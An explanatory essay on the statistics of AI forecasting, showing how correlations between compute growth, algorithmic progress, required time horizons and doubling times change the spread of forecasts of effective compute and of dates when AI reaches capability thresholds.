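The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year (0.54 OOM), and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023 (0.17 OOM). The cost and chip rates add up to about 0.7 OOM a year, matching the rate for training compute.

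A forecaster can therefore use training compute in place of spending and price-performance. The measured growth of training compute already reflects any correlation between those two, so the model needs two growth rates and one correlation instead of three of each.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 6 each year (0.78 OOM). Its estimates ranged from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50.

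Other estimates are just as far apart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, that run from 1.5× a year at small scale to 3×. Its estimates for the whole process run from 3.5× to 10×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× to 60×, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The MIRI range measures how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls, and progress at the frontier may be slower.

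### The spread after several years

Call the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency g₁ and g₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. After t years, effective compute has grown by t(g₁ + g₂) OOM, so the log variance is

t²(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With three factors, the variance of log effective compute after t years is t² times the sum of three rate variances and three covariance terms. The t is squared because an error in a rate accumulates each year. For example, a rate that is 0.1 OOM a year too high makes the forecast 0.4 OOM too high after four years. The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to time, and correlation changes it by the same percentage at every date.

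Suppose training compute grows by 0.70 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, and algorithmic efficiency by 0.78 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.30. Suppose also that the two rates are jointly normal and that today's effective compute is known. The median growth in effective compute over four years is then 4 × 1.48 = 5.92 OOM, a factor of about 830,000.

| Correlation between the two rates | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
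|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation after four years, in OOM | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| 5th percentile of growth | 16,000× | 5,200× | 2,000× |
| 95th percentile of growth | 43 million× | 134 million× | 340 million× |
| Probability of less than 4 OOM | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| Probability of more than 8 OOM | 2% | 6% | 10% |

Raising the correlation between the two rates from 0 to 0.5 widens the distribution by 18% on a log scale, and lowering it from 0 to −0.5 narrows the distribution by 23%. The effect would be larger if the two rates were equally uncertain. Even a correlation of 1 would widen the distribution to only 1.80 orders of magnitude.

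The two standard deviations matter at least as much as ρ, and they are partly guesses. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for past growth in training compute, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.05 OOM a year. The example uses 0.15 because future growth may differ from past growth. The example's standard deviation for algorithmic progress, 0.30, may be too small. If the range of 1× to 50× from Ho and colleagues were a 90% interval, it would be 0.52, and the four-year standard deviation at ρ = 0 would rise from 1.34 to 2.15 OOM. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore help this forecast more than a better estimate of ρ.

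Uncertainty about today's effective compute matters much less. If its standard deviation were 0.3 OOM, roughly a factor of two, the four-year standard deviation would rise only from 1.34 to 1.37 OOM.

The mean is a poor summary of such a wide distribution. It is about 120 times the median when the inputs are independent, and a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the mean by another 6.7.

### Errors that last and errors that cancel

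The example draws each growth rate once per run and uses it for all four years. Drawing new rates every year lets good and bad years partly cancel, so the variance grows with t instead of t². The standard deviation after four years is then √4 × 0.335 = 0.67 OOM, half of the 1.34 OOM from a single draw. Switching to yearly draws therefore changes the standard deviation more than either correlation in the table does. Yearly draws with ρ = 0.5 give 0.79 OOM, which is narrower than the result of a single draw with ρ = −0.5.

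The next table compares three assumptions that give the same uncertainty in the first year. The middle row combines a lasting error, with a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM a year, and a separate yearly error, with a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM.

| Standard deviation of effective compute, in OOM | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New error each year | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Mostly lasting error | 0.34 | 1.24 | 3.04 |
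| One lasting error | 0.34 | 1.34 | 3.35 |

Much of the uncertainty about these rates persists from year to year. If algorithms have been improving by 3× a year and the forecaster believes 6×, the forecast's error will grow by about 0.30 OOM each year that the trend continues, making the forecast 1.2 OOM too high after four years.

Real changes in a trend can also last. Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed to 4.2× a year after about 2018. Growth may soon slow again. Training runs have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, or 0.55 OOM instead of 0.70. Developers might make up the difference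 by using more chips.

The supply of chips also limits growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI points out that they can't keep doing so once they hold a large share of the total. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI chips.

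Some errors cancel over time. A data centre that opens six months late lowers one year's growth and may raise the next. Other changes are one-time jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain of that size permanently raises effective compute by one order of magnitude, but a forecaster who adds it to the yearly growth rate would count it again every year.

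One way to check a model is to calculate the uncertainty it implies in the average growth rate. If growth is drawn independently each year, the ten-year average has a standard deviation of only 0.335/√10 = 0.11 OOM a year. But the 3× and 10× estimates of algorithmic progress differ by 0.52 OOM a year, although they cover different parts of the training process. A ten-year forecast that includes only independent yearly errors is therefore almost certainly too narrow.

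### Shared money and shared chips

Money is the most obvious reason for the two rates to be positively correlated. Developers use it to buy chips for training runs and to pay researchers, who improve the algorithms. In Davidson's model, rising investment drives software research, hardware research and spending on training runs. If investors lost interest, all three would probably slow together. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading AI developers have recently grown 2–3× a year, which would be hard to sustain without rapid growth in funding.

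Algorithmic research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving about 10% for final training runs. Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. A shortage of chips could therefore slow both the growth of training compute and algorithmic progress.

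For a fixed number of chips, a larger training run leaves fewer for experiments, which has an effect in the opposite direction, though probably a small one. Moving from a 90–10 split between experiments and final training runs to an 80–20 split would double compute for final training runs but reduce compute for experiments by only 11%.

How much a compute shortage would affect algorithmic progress depends on whether extra researchers can make up for the missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. The argument that the correlation is positive is therefore stronger than the argument for any particular value.

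### When algorithms get the remainder

The way researchers estimate algorithmic progress can produce a negative correlation. Compute and algorithms have improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in capability came from each. When the data determine the total gain quite well, a higher estimate of compute's contribution means a lower estimate of the contribution from algorithms.

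The results from Ho and colleagues show how this works. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families released by Meta, where every model in a family had the same training recipe. The yearly rise in b is the part of progress that they attribute to algorithms. If compute grows 5× a year, its own contribution is k × ln 5, or 1.61k:

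| Model family used to estimate k | k | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Total gain a year | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5× a year |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4× a year |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20× a year |

The total is almost the same for all three families, and close to the 0.55 units measured directly, but it divides very differently in each. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, although they found no strong reason to exclude it.

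Suppose a program forecasts effective compute and then converts it back into capability. If it draws k and algorithmic progress independently, some runs will combine a k of 0.20 with algorithmic progress of 20× a year. With compute growing 5× a year, capability would then rise by 0.92 units a year. Other runs will combine a k of 0.12 with algorithmic progress of 4× a year, and capability would rise by 0.36 units a year. Neither rate is close to the growth that both estimates were meant to explain. Drawing k and algorithmic progress as a pair avoids this problem.

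In that example the growth of compute was known. If it is uncertain too, the growth rates of compute and algorithmic progress become negatively correlated. Cunningham and colleagues describe the conventional method, which estimates algorithmic progress by subtracting the growth of training compute from total growth. They also warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. With this method, overestimating compute growth by 0.1 OOM a year leads to underestimating algorithmic progress by the same amount, so the sum is still right.

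The size of the correlation follows from the subtraction. Let G be the measured growth rate of effective compute, with an error independent of the error in g₁. Since g₂ = G − g₁, the covariance of g₁ and g₂ is −σ₁². Dividing by σ₁σ₂ gives

ρ = −σ₁/σ₂

With standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.30, the correlation is −0.5, the negative case in the first table. The standard deviation of the sum is then that of G alone, √(0.30² − 0.15²) = 0.26 OOM a year, or 1.04 OOM after four years.

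But that calculation assumes that all the uncertainty about compute growth concerns the past. Epoch AI's interval implies an uncertainty of only about 0.05 OOM a year in past growth, so subtraction would contribute a covariance of −0.05², or −0.0025. The rest of the 0.15, which is about 0.14 because variances add, concerns whether the growth will continue, and shared money and chips matter here. If changes in future algorithmic progress have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.5 with changes in compute growth, they add a covariance of about 0.0106. The net covariance is then about 0.008, which corresponds to ρ = 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOM after four years.

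These inputs are guesses, but based on them, a small positive correlation seems more plausible than a large negative one when past training compute is well measured. The negative part of the correlation matters more if developers keep their training compute secret.

### Correlated beliefs and causal links

A forecaster who learns about one rate can use the correlation to revise what they expect of the other. But the correlation is not enough to work out how algorithmic progress would change if compute growth changed, so the model needs an equation linking the two for that.

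Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests such a link. They tried to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small language models, the improvements they tested gave a total gain of less than 10×, and including improvements from the literature still left the total below 100×.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared models of different sizes and found that some improvements increase efficiency more at larger scale. The older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training compute of 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360×. On a log scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between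 model size and training data, and the benefits of both changes depend on scale.

Their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the extrapolation is long, and they note that the result is sensitive to how LSTMs scale. They also didn't test changes in training data or anything introduced after 2023. Still, if they are right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress happened because developers kept using more compute.

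Their figures also give a rough size for the link. The innovations of 2012 to 2023 were worth perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ operations and 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²², which is an average of 0.36 OOM of extra efficiency for each OOM of compute. If the same relation held in future, the model in the example could use

algorithmic growth = 0.53 + 0.36 × compute growth

which still gives 0.78 OOM a year when compute grows by 0.70. If the 0.53 has a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard deviation of effective compute after four years is 1.45 OOM. But the equation also shows what happens if compute slows. Suppose training runs reach their maximum length and compute growth falls to 0.55 OOM a year:

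| How the model treats the slowdown | Algorithmic growth, OOM a year | Effective compute after four years, OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are unaffected | 0.78 | 5.3 |
| Algorithms slow down according to the equation | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| The forecaster applies a correlation of −0.5 | 0.93 | 5.9 |

The last row has the same total as before the slowdown because, with ρ = −0.5 and these standard deviations, each OOM taken from compute growth adds an OOM to expected algorithmic growth. This is the right adjustment for someone who learns that past compute growth was lower than they thought. But it makes no sense for a real slowdown, because algorithms don't get better when developers can't train for longer.

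The relation might not hold in the future either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep increasing compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, in which case the 0.36 would overstate the loss.

The link could also be stronger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute times algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of training compute has no effect. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become, and no single correlation coefficient can reproduce that ceiling.

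Effective compute can also speed up its own growth, because more capable AI can help with AI research. Davidson's full model includes this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

Feedback makes lasting errors grow faster than linearly over time. Suppose each OOM of effective compute above the forecast adds 0.1 OOM to the next year's growth, and each OOM below it subtracts 0.1 OOM. At ρ = 0, this feedback raises the standard deviation from 1.34 to 1.56 OOM after four years, and from 3.35 to 5.35 OOM after ten. A forecaster who includes the feedback in the equations should not also represent it with a correlation, because that would count the effect twice.

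## The date at which a threshold is crossed

People preparing for advanced AI often want to know when it will reach some level, rather than how far it will have come by a given year. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon doubles at a steady pace, the time left until it reaches a threshold is

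T = N × d

where N is the number of doublings still needed and d is the doubling time. N is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon divided by today's. For example, going from 16-hour tasks to 2,048-hour tasks, which take a person about a work-year, requires 7 doublings.

T is a product of two positive inputs, so its log variance has the usual covariance term:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln N) + Var(ln d) + 2Cov(ln N, ln d)

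### An illustrative forecast

Suppose N and d are jointly lognormal, where N has a median of 7 and a natural-log standard deviation of 0.40, and d has a median of 4 months and a natural-log standard deviation of 0.35. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The median of T is 7 × 4 = 28 months. Its log variance is 0.16 + 0.1225 = 0.2825 if N and d are independent, and a correlation of 0.5 adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14.

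| Correlation between ln N and ln d | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log standard deviation of T | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 80% interval, in months | 17 to 45 | 14 to 55 | 12 to 64 |
| Chance of arrival within 12 months | 1.2% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| Chance of arrival within 36 months | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Chance of arrival after 60 months | 2.2% | 7.6% | 12% |

The chance of crossing the threshold within a year is eight times as high at ρ = 0.5 as at ρ = −0.5, although the median date is the same.

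N counts doublings, so a moderate spread in N implies a huge spread in the required horizon. The 80% interval for N runs from 4.2 to 11.7 doublings. With a starting horizon of 16 hours, the required horizon is then between 7 work-weeks and 26 work-years.

### Growth rates reverse the sign

Some forecasters use a growth rate, r = 1/d, instead of a doubling time. The time left is then N/r, and since ln r = −ln d,

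Var(ln T) = Var(ln N) + Var(ln r) − 2Cov(ln N, ln r)

The growth rate r and the doubling time d have equal log standard deviations, but their correlations with N have opposite signs. The effect of a positive correlation therefore depends on which of the two the model uses. A positive correlation between N and d spreads the dates out, because distant thresholds tend to go with slow growth. A positive correlation between N and r moves the dates closer together, because distant thresholds tend to go with fast growth.

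Forecasts of effective compute usually use the rate version, dividing the orders of magnitude still needed by the orders of magnitude gained each year. An analyst who moves a correlation of 0.5 from the doubling-time version to the rate version without changing its sign would get a 1.2% chance of arrival within 12 months instead of 9.6%. The analyst can catch this mistake by checking whether the runs with the latest dates combine many doublings with slow growth as often as intended.

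### Current doubling times

The estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) depend heavily on the starting year. The UK AI Security Institute measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also fits a trend to METR's results on software tasks. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland give their estimates of the present doubling time, which they had lowered from 5.5 months, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

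| Source | What is doubling | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 50% horizon, since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR | 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR | 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| AISI | METR's 80% horizon, since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| AISI | 80% horizon on cyber tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians | 4 and 4.5 months |

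The 80% interval for d in the illustrative forecast, 2.6 to 6.3 months, covers nearly all of these estimates. But they aren't independent, because AISI and the AI Futures Project both draw on METR's data.

The newest models are hard to place on any of these trends. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has a similar problem because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded its earlier trends and succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks. Forecasters are therefore unsure about both the starting point and the rate of progress.

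Calculating a date from a doubling time also requires knowing the horizon that must be reached, and people disagree much more about that horizon than about the doubling time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the 80% time horizon needed to automate coding was 1 year, while Lifland's was 125 years.

### Whether N and d tend to be high together

One person's general optimism can lower both N and d, making them positively correlated. Kokotajlo has both the lower requirement and the shorter doubling time, and he lowered both in the same update. The AI Futures Project attributes the drop in his requirement from 3 years to 1 to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. That model's measured horizon had also helped to shorten his doubling time.

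This is weak evidence for a strong correlation, because the two forecasters' doubling times differ by only 12%. If one forecaster thought AI needed 7 more doublings and the other 14, their disagreement would contribute a covariance of about 0.02, which corresponds to ρ = 0.15 with the spreads in the illustrative forecast. An older pair of forecasts, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) in *Timelines Forecast*, doesn't show this pattern. Both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, but Lifland required a horizon of 10 years and Jurkovic required one of 1.5 months.

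Fitting a trend line is another source of correlation. If the fitted line is too steep, it will usually be too high at the latest date, so the forecaster will underestimate both the doublings left and the doubling time. The correlation between the errors in the slope and in the level at the latest date is

u/√(v + u²)

where u is the time from the average date in the data to the latest one, and v is the variance of the dates. For many evenly spaced points over a period of length L, u is L/2 and v is L²/12, which gives a correlation of 0.87. At the start of the period the correlation is −0.87, so a forecaster who projects from an early point on the line needs the opposite sign.

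But uncertainty about today's level accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in N. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If that is a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 0.54 doublings, compared with about 2.8 for N. Even if all the uncertainty in d came from fitting the line, the correlation between N and d would be only about 0.87 × 0.54/2.8 = 0.17.

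A flawed benchmark can also affect both inputs, but only if its bias changes over time. If it overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, it makes N too low and leaves d unchanged. When METR changed its set of tasks, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, while the estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, the new tasks lower both N (by 2%) and d (by 21%), and almost all of the change in the date comes from d.

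Surveys can produce a larger joint error. The AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. That quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

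Part of the evidence comes from surveys at the AI company Anthropic, in which estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The next table shows results based on the survey figures as reported, and then results based on the assumption that employees overstated their uplift.

| Assumption about the surveys | Doublings left | Doubling time | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 2.7 | 2.0 months | 5 months |
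| Both overstate uplift minus 1 threefold | 4.2 | 2.0 months | 8 months |
| Only the later one does | 4.2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |

In the last row, one survey error raises both inputs and nearly triples the time left. The AI Futures Project suspects that employees overestimate their uplift, but points out that this wouldn't change the doubling time unless the bias had grown.

There is also reason to expect a negative correlation between N and d. A forecaster may start with a date in mind and adjust the inputs until the model produces it. A higher N then requires a lower d to give the same date, so errors in the two tend to cancel. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased to confirm their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting its parameters. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that three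 methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. If the three results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other because they rely on one person's estimates, together they are worth only about 1.5 independent forecasts.

A small positive correlation seems most plausible for forecasts that set the inputs separately. In the illustrative forecast, a correlation of ρ = 0.3 raises the chance of arrival within 12 months from 5.5% under independence to 8.1%.

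### When growth slows or stops

The lognormal distribution for d assigns almost no probability to very slow growth. With N fixed at 7, the illustrative forecast gives about a 0.002% chance that the wait exceeds ten years. But growth could be that slow if investors lose interest or developers run out of chips.

Suppose instead that the growth rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 doublings a year, with N still at 7. The median wait is again 28 months. A wait of more than t years requires a rate below 7/t, so for t above 7/6,

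P(T > t) = 7/(6t)

The chance of waiting more than 10 years is now 12%, and the chance of waiting more than 50 is 2.3%. Doubling the wait only halves the chance of exceeding it, as in a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so the expected wait is infinite. The same happens with any distribution that gives growth rates near zero a positive probability density.

A forecaster can also add a slowdown as a separate scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth falls to a tenth of its speed, and that the illustrative forecast applies otherwise:

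| Chance of waiting more than ten years | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown scenario | 0.006% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% chance of a slowdown | 9.9% | 9.7% | 10.2% |

Once the model includes this scenario, the correlation hardly affects the chance of a very late date.

Growth may also slow gradually. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed the growth of compute would halve from 2029. If the time horizon in the illustrative forecast grows half as fast after month 36, early dates don't change, but the 90th percentile rises from 55 to 75 months under independence and from 64 to 93 months at ρ = 0.5. The AI Futures Project gives slower growth in compute and staff as one reason uncertainty spreads over so many years at the late end.

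Lifland and Jurkovic's updated time-horizon model, from May 2025, produced results with this lopsided shape. The median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply, was February 2029. The 10th percentile was April 2026 and the 90th was 2052. Counted from May 2025, the median was about four times as far away as the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile was about seven times as far away as the median. In a lognormal distribution, the two ratios would be equal.

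Past data are little help in predicting when a slowdown might come. METR has found no sign of one in the time-horizon data. It also warns that small differences in the early part of a logistic curve, which grows exponentially before levelling off, can lead to very different estimates of the final level. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

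The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes deliberate slowdowns such as government limits. Anyone who uses those forecasts to plan for a late date would need to add the possibility of such a slowdown.

### When growth accelerates

If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which can't happen with steady doublings. For this and other reasons, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a substantial probability to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of length d, the time left is then

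T = d × (1 − 0.9^N)/0.1

| Time to threshold, in months, for d = 4 | N = 4.2 | N = 7 | N = 11.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 20 | 38 | 82 |
| Steady doublings | 17 | 28 | 47 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 14 | 21 | 28 |

As N grows, the result in the last row approaches 40 months but never exceeds it, so the late end of the forecast depends heavily on the assumed 10%, which has little data behind it. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but a one-time increase in reinforcement learning could also explain that.

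The acceleration also makes N and the *average* doubling time negatively correlated, even if N and today's doubling time are independent. The average doubling takes 3.4 months if 4.2 doublings are left, and 2.4 months if 11.7 are left. Adding a negative correlation to the model as well would count this effect twice.

The lognormal account can also fail at the early end, because N can be zero or negative. Lifland's requirement in 2025 had an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years, or a standard deviation of about 5.4 doublings. If someone today were that uncertain and had a median of 7 doublings left, a normal distribution for N would give a 10% chance that AI had already crossed the threshold, which a lognormal distribution would rule out.

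### A model in which progress speeds up research

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 doesn't multiply a number of doublings by a doubling time. One of the milestones it forecasts is the Automated Coder. At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In outline, the calculation works as follows:

1. Convert the trend in time horizons over calendar time into a trend over effective compute, and extend it to the required horizon. This gives the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs.
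2. Simulate effective compute over time. Algorithms improve with research effort, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.
3. As effective compute rises, let AI automate a larger share of coding. This lets researchers run more experiments, though the supply of compute limits how many, and speeds up the improvement of algorithms.
4. Record the date when effective compute reaches the level from the first step.

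Growth speeds up as AI automates more of the coding and slows if compute or staff grow more slowly, so no single value of d describes the whole path. With the parameters Kokotajlo used in December 2025, replacing the accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady one moved the projected arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

A comparison of the two forecasters' parameters in April 2026 illustrates how the result differs from a simple product. The AI Futures Project started with Kokotajlo's parameters and changed two of them to Lifland's, one after the other:

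| Change | Automated Coder date | Delay in the model | Delay with steady doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's parameters | June 2028 | | |
| Doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months | October 2028 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Required horizon from 1 to 125 years | December 2029 | 14 months | 31 months |

The last column applies T = N × d to the same changes, counting from April 2026. Changing the doubling time moves the model's date about as much as the formula predicts. But the higher requirement adds 7 doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each, and in the model they take less than half that time. Correlation between the requirement and the doubling time therefore affects this model less than the formula would suggest.

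The same structure also links the date to the speed of progress afterwards. Some parameters determine how much automation speeds up research both before and after AI takes over coding. The forecasters also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, which is skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. Later improvements in research taste accelerated progress at least as strongly as in the forecasters' previous model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Multiplying the separate probabilities of a 2027 arrival and an acceleration this strong would therefore give about half the model's probability of both. A later date could also lead to faster progress afterwards, because it gives developers more time to accumulate chips.

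### Early and late dates

When growth is steady, assuming independence has the same effect on both ends of the distribution:

| True correlation between N and d | Chance of arrival before a date earlier than the median | Chance of arrival after a date later than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Too low | Too low |
| Negative | Too high | Too high |

If N and the doubling time d are positively correlated, assuming independence understates the risk that AI will arrive too early for a government that needs time to prepare, and the risk that it will arrive too late for a company that has borrowed money expecting it soon. If the correlation is negative, assuming independence overstates both risks. These effects are reversed when the forecaster uses a growth rate instead of a doubling time.

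At ρ = 0.5, a government that needs 12 months to prepare would underestimate its risk by almost half if it assumed the inputs were independent. A government that needs 36 months, which is longer than the median wait, would slightly overestimate its risk by making the same assumption.

Acceleration can matter about as much as correlation for early dates. In the illustrative forecast with independent inputs, the chance of arrival within 12 months rises from 5.5% to 11.5% if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This is a larger increase than a correlation of 0.5 produces. Using an outdated growth rate can also lead a forecaster to underestimate the chance of early arrival. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts of software engineering ability made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

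For dates many years away, the forecaster should first estimate how likely growth is to slow sharply or stop. In the example with a 10% chance of a slowdown, assuming independence gave nearly the right chance of waiting more than ten years at either correlation. A lognormal model without the slowdown gave a chance of at most 1.3%, whichever correlation the forecaster chose.
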